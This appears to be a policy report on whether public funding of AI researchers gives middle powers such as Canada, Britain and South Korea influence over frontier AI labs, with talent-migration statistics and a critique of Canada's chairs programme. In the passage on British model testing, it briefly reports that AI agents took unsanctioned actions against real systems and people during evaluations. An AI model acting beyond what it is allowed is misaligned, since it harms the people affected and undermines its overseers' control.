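# Does Funding Domestic AI Talent Give a Country Influence over Frontier AI?

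## What would count as influence over frontier AI, and how could funding researchers buy it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Older AI programs mostly did one job, while a general-purpose system can write text and computer code, answer scientific questions, make images and carry out tasks on a computer. The few companies that can train the most capable systems are called frontier labs, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2017 many governments, most of them in countries without a frontier lab, have spent public money on training, recruiting and keeping AI researchers. Their reasons are mostly economic, but they also hope for a say in how the most advanced AI develops.

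### Frontier systems and what goes into them

Where the frontier begins is a matter of convention. California's lawmakers put the line at models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and kept the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to a summary in the National Law Review. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses California's definition to call a jurisdiction an "AI middle-power" if no developer headquartered there had trained a model at that level by the end of July 2026. More ordinarily, a middle power is a country with real economic or technical weight that is neither the United States nor China. The two definitions overlap heavily, though the paper also includes Kenya and Nigeria because of the rules they are drafting.

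France and Canada are borderline cases. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both train general-purpose models, but both fall below the threshold on estimated compute. In *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in June 2026, Canadian ministers nonetheless describe the country as home to one of only a handful of frontier model companies in the world, evidently meaning Cohere.

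Training a frontier system takes data, specialised labour, compute, energy and capital, and middle powers are short of most of these. Compute means the specialised chips that train and run the system, along with the software and buildings that keep them working. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the AI compute that the research group Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Their capital spending should pass $700 billion in 2026 (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026). OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2024 and, according to Epoch AI, did so again in 2025.

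Canada's first national AI strategy, in 2017, cost C$125 million over several years. The two sums pay for different things, but the gap helps explain why funding talent appeals to finance ministries. Training researchers costs much less, and universities in mid-sized countries already know how to do it.

### What governments pay for, and why

A talent strategy is public spending meant to train, attract or keep AI researchers. It usually includes research chairs, institutes, scholarships and easier visas. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), drawn up by the technology investor Matt Clifford, recommended a scholarship scheme starting with 100 students, 25 more senior fellowships, new visa routes for graduates of leading AI universities, and a state headhunting team to bring a small number of elite researchers to Britain.

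Officials began to cite influence over AI only after they had designed these programmes for other purposes. *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the Department of Finance's news release for the Canadian programme, promised middle-class jobs and a country that companies would want to invest in. The OECD's *Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* page adds that the activity has to remain in Canada for the country to benefit. Neither text mentions influencing AI developed by others. By 2025 Clifford was arguing that Britain needed companies at the frontier so that it would have "influence on future AI's values, safety and governance", and in 2026 Canadian ministers justified more research chairs partly by the wish to shape the future of AI.

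### Influence as a difference

"Influence" needs a stricter meaning than it usually gets in such documents. Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, found one in a traffic example. A man stands on a street corner and commands every driver to keep to the right side of the road, and every driver does. Nobody would credit him with power over them, because they would have driven on the right anyway. A policeman who turns the traffic off its normal route does have power. For Dahl, a political scientist, A has power over B to the extent that A gets B to do something that B would not otherwise do. He used "power" and "influence" interchangeably for this idea and measured it with a subtraction:

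M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B responds in a certain way if A acts, and p₂ is the probability that B does so if A does not act. Dahl imagines a student, Jones, who has one chance in a hundred of reading a book over the holidays. If Dahl politely recommends the book and the chance stays at one in a hundred, M is zero. If he threatens to fail Jones and the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, M is 0.98.

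A country has influence over frontier AI when a frontier lab, or the government that lab answers to, does something it would not have done without that country. Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, argues that private firms, not states, are writing the rules of the AI era, which would make the labs the only ones worth influencing. But in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its strongest models, which Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, take as proof of how much everyone else depends on Washington.

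By this test, countries often have less influence than they appear to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that British officials find a flaw in a new model and the lab delays its release. The lab had a 0.8 probability of finding the flaw and delaying anyway, and British testing raised the probability of a delay to 0.95. British influence on the decision was therefore 0.15, though ministers would probably claim full credit.

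Nobody observes p₂, because a lab makes each decision only once and its staff may not know what they would otherwise have done. Dahl offers two easier checks. The country's act has to come before the lab's response, and there has to be some connection between them. He gives the example of a company president whose new policies are always obeyed at once, but only because the head of sales proposed each one beforehand. A government that announces a safety commitment the labs had already drafted is in a similar position.

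Dahl also separates the base of power, meaning the resources an actor could use, from the response those resources produce. A base has no effect on its own. This distinction is the most useful part of his scheme for judging talent policy, because most of the figures that governments publish describe a base. Prestige is part of Canada's base, since three of the field's most honoured scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, did groundbreaking work there. Counts of publications or notable models also describe a base. Economic benefit is a good reason to fund research, and Canadian ministers put the number of AI-related jobs at 150,000, but a country can have those jobs without influencing any lab's decisions.

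### Five channels

A country could bring about such a change by building a system at home, inspecting other people's systems, persuading, making rules, or bargaining.

South Korea's government backs domestic consortia that compete to produce national models under the Sovereign AI Foundation Model project. Owning a model does not by itself give a country influence. It would if customers could credibly switch to that model, so that foreign suppliers had to offer better terms, or if the company that built it reached the frontier, which would put a frontier lab under the country's own laws.

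Britain is the clearest example of a country inspecting frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced systems, reported in July 2026 that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people nineteen times in ten evaluation runs. In most countries, the developer decides how to respond to such a finding. Schwab and colleagues found that governments had given almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample the power to act on their results.

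Persuasion works through argument and reputation. Bengio, who works in Montreal, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which over 100 independent experts wrote to inform governments about AI risks. But like Dahl's polite recommendation to Jones, a widely read report can fail to change the probability that anyone acts differently.

Rules give a government influence over companies that want access to its market. The European Union's AI Act puts extra obligations on developers of general-purpose models that carry systemic risk, and Brookings credits access to the European market with changing the behaviour of large US technology companies. Of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped across twenty jurisdictions, 22 percent are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated.

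To bargain, a country needs something it can grant or withhold that a lab or another government wants. South Korea, for example, could tie shipments of the high-bandwidth memory chips its companies make to guaranteed access to American models, though it has not done so.

Researchers matter much more for some of these channels than for others. Nobody can build or inspect a frontier system without them. Persuasion seems to depend on a handful of famous people, and it is hard to see how a government could deliberately produce one. A rule's influence depends mainly on the size of the market it covers, although somebody competent has to write it. Bargaining power depends mostly on factories, minerals and energy.

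### From a doctorate to a changed decision

The hope behind talent policy is a chain of events. A government pays to train or recruit a researcher, who stays in the country and works on frontier systems or their safety. The researcher works somewhere that lets the state use the work, such as a public institute or an advisory post. A lab or a foreign government then changes course because of that work.

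Some people drop out at each step, and the losses compound. The example below follows a hypothetical government that funds 100 AI doctorates. Its rates are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates for any country.

| Step | Assumed rate | Left from 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would not have trained in the country without the money | 70% | 70 |
| Stays | 50% | 35 |
| Works on frontier systems or their safety | 20% | 7 |
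| Does work that the state can call on | 30% | 2.1 |
| Changes a decision by a lab or foreign government | 5% | 0.1 |

None of these rates is absurdly low, yet funding 100 doctorates gives the government only roughly a one-in-ten chance of changing one decision. At that rate, it would need to fund about 950 doctorates for each decision it changed. The top row applies Dahl's subtraction again, this time to students, by excluding those who would have taken the same doctorate without public money.

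The table also shows where extra effort would help. If the government kept all 70 people, the result would only double, to about 0.2. If retention stayed at 50 percent but the government doubled both the share who work on frontier or safety problems and the share whose work the state can use, the result would rise to about 0.4. Talent strategies put much more effort into keeping people in the country than into what they work on and who they work for.

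The table simplifies in several ways. Talent is very uneven, so an average hides the one researcher in a thousand who founds a company or chairs an international panel. Clifford's case for headhunting relies on the possibility that a single recruit starts the next DeepMind or OpenAI. Influence can also depend on having enough people in one place. Seven safety researchers scattered over seven universities cannot test a frontier model, but the same seven might if they worked in one building, with access to the model and a mandate. The table also counts no influence from anyone who leaves, which is a contestable choice.

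### Four views of what the money buys

The optimistic view is that AI talent gives a country a say in frontier AI. Top AI researchers are scarce, and Clifford expects an "outsized role" for the countries that attract them. He points out that the United States is both the top destination for these researchers and the source of recent breakthroughs. This is weak evidence, because the United States also has most of the compute and capital. The British safety institute is a better example. The government hired strong researchers, labs let them test models before release, and Clifford counts this as a real source of influence. It shows that expertise can give a country access to the labs. Whether that access changes anything is a separate and more important question.

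Sceptics answer that talent programmes subsidise foreign labs, because a middle power pays for the long and uncertain work of schooling and early research, and a richer foreign company then hires the people it trained. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) makes a case for "sovereign AI" strategies, and the usual example is DeepMind. In Chatham House's account, British universities and investors nurtured the company, Google bought it in 2014 for around $500 million, and a steady stream of AI professionals then left for the United States or for industry. Canadian ministers concede something similar when they write that too much Canadian innovation "is captured and scaled elsewhere". However, DeepMind still has its headquarters in London, and some of the people who left would have gone abroad with or without a public grant.

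A third camp accepts that many researchers leave but argues that their home country can still benefit. Economists distinguish brain drain, the loss a country suffers when skilled people it trained work abroad, from brain circulation, in which emigrants send back knowledge, contacts or money, or return with better skills. The Chinese state offers financial incentives to citizens who return after studying or working abroad, which suggests that it values what they gained there. An emigrant inside a frontier lab might give their home country influence by explaining the lab to officials there or arguing for their concerns within it. But the emigrant works for the lab, and employment contracts limit what staff can pass on. Frontier developers also have commercial reasons to keep their most important information secret, so less may flow home than in sciences where researchers usually publish their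 findings.

The last view is that talent matters only alongside compute and capital. Leicht, who writes on AI policy for middle powers, thinks these countries should not try to build their own models, because almost all of them are far behind the United States and China in energy, compute and talent. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* recommends instead that mid-sized economies pool their compute and researchers to build competitive frontier models together. They disagree about whether pooling can close the gap, but in both accounts researchers alone would not be enough. An essay on the OECD's AI site suggests that a well-resourced multinational project could attract people who would otherwise go to Silicon Valley. If that is right, a government that wants to keep its researchers might do better to buy chips than to fund more scholarships.

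This last argument applies most strongly to building models. Testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so a country that could never afford a frontier lab might still employ people who can evaluate the labs' models, provided the labs give them access.

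## Where do AI researchers train, and where do they end up working?

Most talent strategies assume that researchers must stay in a country to benefit it. Retention is also the only step between a doctorate and influence that anyone has measured across many countries at once. The longest-running measurement tracks researchers who publish at one conference, Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which accepts several thousand papers a year through competitive review. Because acceptance is a mark of standing, these authors serve as a rough list of the world's leading AI researchers.

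MacroPolo (2019), an American think tank, began the series with papers from the 2018 conference. It recorded where each author came from, where they went to graduate school and where they were then based, and found that Chinese-born researchers did only about 9 percent of the most elite work. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) compared authors from 2019 and 2022 and found the United States still well ahead as a place to work. After MacroPolo closed in 2025, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang revived the count in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026).

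### The Carnegie count

The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. The Carnegie Endowment study covers 10,280 of these authors, the 40 percent whose careers Ma and Yang could follow from first degree to current employer. The career histories come from OpenReview, where authors submit papers and enter their own career details. The team processed the histories with AI coding tools and had people check the results (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). The 2022 edition of the study used a much smaller sample, chosen at random, of about 3,150 authors, judging by its percentages.

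A researcher counts as being from the country where they took their first degree, whatever their nationality. The retention rate and the net flow follow from that:

retention rate = (first degree in the country and working there) ÷ (first degree in the country)

net flow = (working in the country) − (first degree in the country)

In the 2025 sample, 5,903 authors had a first degree from China, and 4,056 of them worked there, a retention rate of 68.7 percent. Another 118 had come from elsewhere, so 4,174 researchers worked in China, 1,729 fewer than had earned first degrees there. The figures below are from the study's charts, as reported in the Korean newspaper 헤럴드경제's article *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026). The net flows for Europe and South Korea are approximate because they are calculated from rounded shares.

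| Place | Share of authors with a first degree from there | Share of authors working there | Retention rate | Net flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 57.4% | 40.6% | 68.7% | −1,729 |
| United States | 13.3% | 34.2% | 88.7% | +2,145 |
| Europe (without the UK) | 6.4% | 6.9% | 60.1% | about +50 |
| South Korea | 5.7% | 4.7% | 77.2% | about −100 |
| United Kingdom | – | 3.0% | – | – |
| Singapore | – | 2.6% | – | – |
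| Canada | – | at most 2.6% | – | – |

Carnegie's written findings do not mention Canada. The Korean article ranks the six places where most of the authors work, ending with Singapore at 271 people, and Canada is not among them. If Ma and Yang counted Canada separately, at most 271 of the authors work there.

In 2022 the United States had led China by 46.4 percent to 27.1 percent, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. Two changes of about equal size produced the reversal. The share of authors with a Chinese first degree rose from 46 to 57 percent, and the share of that group working in China rose from 57 to 69 percent. Together, these changes raised Chinese-educated researchers working in China from 26 to 39 percent of the sample, whereas either change alone would have raised the figure to about 32 percent.

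Chance does not explain the rise in retention. The 2022 sample had 1,460 authors with Chinese first degrees, so its sampling error is about 2.5 points either way, against a rise of 12. I would worry more about

 the authors missing from the 2025 sample. Three in five had incomplete histories, and if company staff, say, fill in their profiles less often than academics, a comparison with the random sample of 2022 is off by an unknown amount. A separate analysis by The Economist gives some idea of the margin. It put the share of 2025 authors who started out in China at 51 percent, six points below Carnegie's figure, and the share in 2019 at 29 percent. Both numbers appear in 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news site's digest of a Washington Post article by Ma. The two analyses agree on the direction.

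The United States still gains far more researchers from migration than any other country. In the Carnegie sample, 2,300 people had moved there from other countries and 155 had left. About 1,250 of the arrivals had a first degree from China, and they made up 36 percent of everyone in the sample working in the United States. Carnegie also reports 30 Chinese-educated researchers in the United States for every American-educated one in China, down from 46 in 2022. The change in that ratio depends on very few people, roughly 40 American-educated researchers in China in 2025 and ten in 2022.

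A retention rate alone doesn't show whether a country or region gains or loses people overall. South Korea keeps 77 percent of its graduates, the second-highest rate in the study, yet has a net loss of about 100 people, because about 130 left and only about 35 arrived. Europe keeps 60 percent but has a small net gain, with about 260 departures and 310 arrivals. Carnegie treats Europe as one region, so it counts a Portuguese graduate working in Zurich as having stayed, but apparently not one working in London.

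### When one country's numbers grow

Countries' shares of a conference's authors add up to 100 percent, so growth in Chinese participation lowers every other country's share even if nothing changes there. The share of authors with first degrees from outside China fell from 53.7 to 42.6 percent between 2022 and 2025. A country that made up the same proportion of that group in both years would have lost about a fifth of its overall share.

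Among authors who took their first degrees outside China, Europe's share rose from 13.4 to 15 percent and South Korea's rose from 9 to 13 percent. Carnegie describes Europe as faltering, partly because its share of all first degrees slipped from 7.2 to 6.4 percent. India's share of the group educated outside China fell from 11.5 to 9.4 percent. The proportion of that group working in the United States also fell, from 59 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2025. Growth in the number of authors educated in China therefore does not fully explain the Indian or American decline.

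Rankings of institutions have the same problem because they count researchers. Peking University and Tsinghua University took the first two places in 2025, and South Korea's KAIST rose from 15th to third. ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of the top 30, which could happen even if neither lost any researchers.

### What a first degree misses

Someone who takes a first degree in Tehran, a doctorate in Montreal and a job in San Francisco counts in the Carnegie data as a loss for Iran and a gain for the United States. Canada does not appear in the count, although it paid for the most expensive part of the training. If the person had stayed in Montreal, Canada would have recorded a gain, but its retention rate would not have changed, because that rate covers only people with Canadian first degrees.

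How much this matters depends on how many doctoral students come from abroad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Canadian universities award 100 AI doctorates, 30 to people with Canadian first degrees and 70 to people with first degrees from elsewhere. Twenty of the first group stay in Canada, and so do 35 of the second. Retention by first degree is 20 out of 30, or 67 percent. Retention by doctorate is 55 out of 100, or 55 percent. The net flow is a gain of 25 people, 35 arrivals minus 10 departures. All three figures are accurate, but only the 55 percent measures how many of the people Canada trained as researchers stayed.

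Two well-known careers show how much the definition matters. He Kaiming took his first degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate in Hong Kong. At Microsoft's research lab in Beijing, he co-wrote the paper on deep residual networks (ResNet), a design that most generative AI models now draw on. He is now a professor at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind. Fei-Fei Li grew up in Sichuan, took her first degree at Princeton and built her career in the United States. Carnegie's rules count He as a researcher China lost and Li as an American who stayed in the United States.

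He worked in Beijing for an American company, which raises a further difficulty in assigning researchers to countries. A study could count a researcher at Google DeepMind in London under Britain, where the office is, or under the United States, where the parent company is. Neither answer is wrong, but a government hoping for influence has reason to care who the employer is.

MacroPolo's first count, in 2019, used authors' current affiliations, including universities where they were still studying. Many conference authors are doctoral students who have not yet decided where to work. If the 2025 figures include them, part of China's higher retention rate may come from students who have not left yet.

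NSDPI's *Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Supply Chain* (2024), from a research institute at the University of Virginia, examined whether top AI researchers stayed in the country where they did their research training, which is closer to what a government funding doctorates needs to know. It found that fewer were staying in the United States and that American allies lagged in both training and retention. Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) tracked where Chinese researchers who were in the United States in the 2019 sample had gone since. Following the same people keeps changes in the conference from affecting the results, but it leaves out newer graduates. The study concluded that American strength in AI had lasted and that it relied on Chinese talent. The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*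 (2025) reported that some of the group had returned to institutions in China.

### Conference authors and frontier-lab staff

Influence over frontier AI depends on a much smaller group than the authors at one conference, and the two groups may overlap less than they used to. Google, Microsoft and Meta were among the ten institutions with the most NeurIPS authors in 2022, but by 2025 only Google remained, in seventh place. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey from Stanford University, attributes over 90 percent of 2025's notable AI models to industry. Yet industry's contributions to the 100 most-cited AI papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. The leading labs have also stopped disclosing basic facts about their most expensive models. A sample of published authors will miss many of the people who build these models.

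Direct counts of lab staff are scarce, but 凤凰网 gives two figures. The Economist found that 15 percent of the contributors to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, held at least one degree from a Chinese university. A leaked list of the first members of Meta's superintelligence team suggested that half came from China. The conference figure for the United States, 36 percent, lies between the two.

Part of the gap is probably due to differences in who is counted. A contributor list for a large model can include engineers and product staff who never publish, while Meta's team was a small group of recruits. "From China" may also refer to birth or nationality, whereas the GPT-5 count is based on degrees. Either way, the conference share is a poor guide to the staff of any particular lab. The reported counts cover only Chinese backgrounds, so they don't show how many frontier-lab staff trained in Canada,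 Britain or South Korea.

### What professional profiles show

Profiles that people post online, or that companies assemble about them, are a second source of data. They cover far more people than a conference does and can record moves year by year.

The Stanford HAI report includes LinkedIn data on the net migration of AI talent, calculated as the number of members classed as AI talent who arrived in a country minus the number who left, per 10,000 LinkedIn members there. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates had a net gain of 4.40 per 10,000, Singapore 1.36, Canada 1.23, the United States 1.22, the United Kingdom 1.04 and Germany 0.17. On this measure, Canada gains AI workers at almost the same rate as the United States.

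Small countries do well on this measure. One with 500,000 LinkedIn members would need a net gain of only about 260 people to match Luxembourg, which ranked first at 5.23 per 10,000 members. The exact figures also deserve little trust, because another chart in the same report gives 2025 values of 7.76 for Luxembourg and 0.07 for Canada. These charts don't include mainland China.

Stanford's other source is Zeki, a talent-analytics firm that identifies AI authors and inventors outside China from their research, datasets and models. It found 220,520 in the United States, 34,370 in the United Kingdom and 31,450 in Canada. Canada has the most per 100,000 people of the three, with 76 against 65 in the United States and 50 in the United Kingdom. But according to ETV Bharat (2026), an Indian news outlet, Canada's net flow in the Stanford report went from strong inflows around 2020 to −7.1 in 2025.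 India had the largest net outflow, at −16.9.

Canada gains AI talent according to LinkedIn and loses it according to Zeki. LinkedIn's category includes people who apply AI in banks and software companies, while Zeki's includes only people who publish, patent or release something. Both can be right, because a country can attract the first group while losing the second. But the two datasets differ in so many other ways that the contrast does not prove this happened in Canada.

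The disagreement about South Korea is harder to explain. Zeki found 5,960 authors and inventors there, less than a fifth of the Canadian total, but in the Carnegie sample South Korea had 487 researchers and Canada at most 271. South Korean researchers may be unusually concentrated at the top of the field, or Zeki may miss many researchers there. Counts of the whole workforce vary just as widely. Digital Science, another data company, counts 14,000 active AI researchers in the United States, about a sixteenth of Zeki's figure. A national total is hard to interpret without knowing whom the company counted as a researcher.

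The sources appear to conflict most sharply over the United States. Zeki's data show the number of AI researchers and developers moving there down 89 percent since 2017, including a fall of 80 percent in the last year alone, while Carnegie shows a net American gain of 2,145 people. Zeki measures the flow of new arrivals, whereas Carnegie measures a stock by comparing where people took their first degree with where they work now. Someone who moved in 1998 therefore counts as much in Carnegie's figure as someone who moved last spring. Even if arrivals stopped tomorrow, the American surplus would take years to disappear.

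Zeki's two percentages imply that moves to the United States were still at about 55 percent of their 2017 level a year earlier, so about half of the fall happened in a single year. Some of that year's drop may reflect a delay in the data, since people who have just moved take time to update their profiles or publish from a new address. Zeki also tracks only talent outside China, so its figures may miss much of the movement from China, which sends the most researchers.

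Canada looks better in broader profile data, but these data have little to do with frontier research. Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2026), in *Global brain drain and gain in high-potential student mobility*, used LinkedIn's advertising tools to find graduates of 1,504 ranked universities who had moved abroad. The United States had received 38.4 percent of them, the United Kingdom 7.9 percent, Canada 6.8 percent and the United Arab Emirates 5.2 percent. The data cover graduates in every subject and leave out Iran and Russia, which the platform does not offer. The study also defines a move as a change of country between two jobs, so someone who goes straight from a Montreal doctorate to a first job in San Francisco is not counted unless their profile lists the doctorate as employment.

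Employment records could in principle fill that gap. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used about 535 million of them and found that AI hiring had become more concentrated. The top tenth of firms hired 73 percent of AI workers who changed employer in 2022, up from 56 percent in 2010. But they included only moves between firms headquartered in the same market, defined as the United States, Europe or Southeast Asia. This excludes an engineer who leaves a French company for Google, even if the new job is also in Paris.

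### The size and direction of the flows

The largest flow by far is from China to the United States. About 1,250 Chinese-educated researchers in the Carnegie sample work in the United States, more than all the researchers in the sample who work in South Korea, the United Kingdom and Singapore combined. The share of Chinese-educated researchers who work in the United States fell from 32 percent in 2022 to 21 percent in 2025.

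China and the United States together employed 73.5 percent of the authors in 2022 and 74.8 percent in 2025, so the share working in other countries fell only from 26.5 to 25.2 percent, even though Chinese universities greatly increased their output in that period. Individual middle powers also gain or lose few researchers on net. If the 40 percent of authors whom Carnegie traced are typical of the rest, South Korea's net loss across the whole conference is around 250 people, few enough that one or two large employers could reverse it.

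It is unclear whether Canada gains or loses AI talent overall. LinkedIn's data show it gaining AI workers, while Zeki's show it losing authors and inventors. The conference data show only that fewer of the leading researchers work in Canada than in Singapore. None of these sources tracks people who earned their doctorates at Canadian universities.

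## Did Canada's talent strategy keep its researchers?

In early 2017, technology executives and university leaders lobbied Canada's federal government for money to train AI researchers and keep them in the country, according to *Canada may be losing ground in AI research race, analysis suggests* (Hemmadi, 2024). The government responded that year with the world's first fully funded national AI strategy. Ministers began to talk about influence much later, but the programme can fairly be judged on retention, which was a goal from the start. Retention has differed between professors, doctoral graduates and the much larger number of people who work with AI in companies.

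### Three rounds of funding

The first phase of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy ran from 2017 to 2022 and cost C$125 million. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) led its design and still runs the research side with three institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. The strategy's main tool for keeping researchers is the Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a university research post with five years of flexible funding. The fullest official account of the programme is the *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department in charge of the strategy. In the evaluation's survey, 85 percent of chairs listed the freedom to recruit researchers and students among the programme's benefits.

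The second phase provides C$443.8 million from 2021 to 2031, but less than half of that is for researchers. CIFAR received C$208 million for chairs, research and training. Industry clusters, which subsidise companies' AI projects, got C$125 million, and the three institutes got C$60 million to help businesses use AI. The government also set aside C$40 million for computing and C$8.6 million for technical standards.

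Funding for computing matters for retention too. ISED's *What We Heard Report* (2024) summarises consultations in which participants described Canada losing skilled people to countries with more funding and better access to advanced computers. Most of the work on the C$40 million upgrade ran one to two years late, and the agency responsible spent none of the C$618,628 it had budgeted for the upgrade in 2022-23.

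By July 2025, CIFAR and the institutes had warned the government of an "unprecedented global war for AI talent" and said that they would lose their means of recruiting after March 31, 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Experts warn Canada risks losing top researchers in ‘global war for AI talent’* (2026). Reporters obtained their letter through an access-to-information request. The fund lasts until 2031, but recruiting would probably end earlier because a five-year chair that began after March 2026 would outlast the money.

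The letter's signatories asked for C$186 million over ten years, as part of a C$434 million proposal that also covered start-ups. The C$186 million comes to about C$148,000 a year for each of the 126 chairs then in post, so they were probably asking for enough to keep the programme at its existing size. The autumn budget did not include the money, and in January 2026 the AI minister's office said it had no decision to announce. In June the Government of Canada promised in its new strategy to raise the number of chairs from 130 to nearly 200. The institutes will also share C$130 million for turning research into companies, as McLauchlan (2026) reports in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*.

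The chairs survived and grew, but the delay probably hurt recruitment. Academics start looking for posts nine to twelve months ahead, as the institutes had pointed out, and the government was silent for most of the hiring season for 2026-27.

### What the evaluators could see

The chairs programme did well against its own targets. The number of chairs rose from 113 in 2021-22 to 129 in 2023-24, close to the goal of 135 for March 2026. In 2023-24, 310 students supervised by chairs graduated, against a target of 160. When ISED's evaluators asked chairs whether they had considered other jobs, 40 percent had considered a similar position abroad, and another 21 percent had considered positions both in Canada and abroad. The evaluators took the combined 61 percent as evidence that the programme attracts and retains researchers.

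The survey is limited evidence for that conclusion. Only 72 of 120 chairs replied, so 61 percent is about 44 people. Considering a job abroad is also far short of having an offer, and most ambitious academics have probably considered one at some point. The survey went only to current chairs, though the answers of those who had left would have been the most useful. The institutes acknowledged that earlier holders had gone to Elon Musk's company xAI, ETH Zurich and MIT.

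The interviews have a similar problem. The evaluators spoke to 38 people: six managers at ISED, 14 leaders of organisations that the strategy funds, 15 chairs and scientific advisers, and three members of the strategy's national programme committee. All of them ran the strategy, advised it or received money from it, and the evaluators worked for the department that oversees it. The interviewees may still have been right, but they had good reasons to be generous, as did the surveyed chairs, 84 percent of whom called the strategy extremely important.

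The evaluators had no comparison group. They could have used AI professors in Canada who hold no chair, candidates who narrowly missed one, or Canadian scientists in a neighbouring field. In their appendix on limitations, they mention the difficulty of separating the strategy's effect from that of other federal AI programmes, which they tried to address by exploring the question in more detail with people in the Canadian AI sector. In Dahl's terms, they estimated p₁, the probability that a professor with a chair works in Canada, but not p₂, the probability that the same professor would have worked there without one.

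The survey gives a rough upper bound on how many chairs are in Canada because of the programme. If the respondents were typical, and every chair who considered a post abroad would have taken it without the programme, then the programme accounts for 79 of the 129 chairs, at about C$263,000 a year each. If only a third of those 79 would have gone, which is an invented rate, it accounts for 26, at about C$800,000 a year each. Either might be a reasonable price for a leading scientist, but a government deciding whether to fund 70 more chairs would want to know which it is paying.

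Turnover is another rough indication of retention. The government says it has funded over 150 researchers through the chairs, and about 130 now hold one, so at least 20 or so have given theirs up since the programme began. Some may have retired or moved to a company in Toronto. Even if all of them emigrated, roughly six out of seven funded researchers stayed, which is a good record for a group that foreign employers recruit.

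The evaluation has the least information about graduates. The evaluators counted 310 of them and recorded what proportion came from underrepresented groups, but not where they went to work. One of the strategy's official goals is for Canada to produce more highly qualified people in AI, and graduates who move abroad immediately count fully towards it.

### Ten percent or three percent?

Reports give conflicting figures for Canada's share of the world's top AI researchers. ISED's evaluators reported that Canada had 10 percent of the world's most elite AI researchers in 2019, second only to the United States, but 3 percent in 2022, when it ranked sixth. Yet *The Rise of the Canadian Venture Scientist* (Marceau, Létourneau et al., 2026), a January 2026 report by Mila and the consultancy Bain, still gave Canada 10 percent of the world's top AI researchers, as did Mila's accompanying press release,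 *Canada's AI moment is now* (2026).

Both figures come originally from MacroPolo's count of NeurIPS authors. MacroPolo calls researchers "top-tier" if they wrote an accepted paper, which puts them in roughly the top 20 percent of the field, and "most elite" if the conference chose their paper for oral presentation. The 10 percent and 3 percent figures both describe the most elite group, three years apart.

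The older figures lasted because officials and institutes kept copying them. Marceau and colleagues cite a web page that ISED wrote for its consultation on computing. By May 2026 that page gave the newer figures, 3 percent and sixth place. An earlier version may well have given the older ones, since a federal news release, *Canada to Drive Billions in Investments to Build Domestic AI Compute Capacity*, also put Canada at 10 percent and in second place. ISED had already published the 3 percent figure in November 2024.

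The C.D. Howe Institute (2025), a Canadian think tank, published remarks from a 2025 conference that credit the 10 percent to the OECD and date it to 2024. The share and the rank match MacroPolo's for 2019, so this is probably the same number credited to a different source and given a later date. The remarks also use "top-tier" where MacroPolo used "most elite", and MacroPolo's top-tier group is about ten times as large.

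Marceau and colleagues argue that Canada's share of AI venture capital should match its share of talent, which would mean a fivefold increase from about $2 billion to about $10 billion a year. With the talent share corrected from 10 percent to 3, the same reasoning calls for about $3 billion.

It is less clear that Canada really lost two-thirds of its standing in three years, because the 2019 figure is based on very few people. According to Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2019 Venue Overview*, NeurIPS selected only 36 of 6,743 submissions for oral presentation that year, which is why ISED's evaluators describe the group as the top 0.5 percent. If those papers had four authors each, the group was about 144 people, and Canada's tenth was about 14. One more selected paper from a Canadian laboratory could have raised the share by two or three points.

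The 2022 group was much larger. MacroPolo defines the elite as about the top 2 percent, and the conference's acceptance figures imply about 10,400 submissions, so perhaps 200 papers and 800 authors qualified. Canada's 3 percent share would be about 24 people. On these rough assumptions, the number of elite researchers in Canada rose even though the country's share fell.

Elissa Strome, who directs the strategy at CIFAR, told Hemmadi that the data mainly reflected the rise of China, whose share of elite researchers grew from almost nothing to 12 percent. If China's gain had reduced every other country's share in proportion, the American share would have fallen from 65 to 57 percent, which it did, and Canada's would have fallen from 10 to about 9. China's rise therefore explains the whole American decline but only about one of the seven points that Canada lost.

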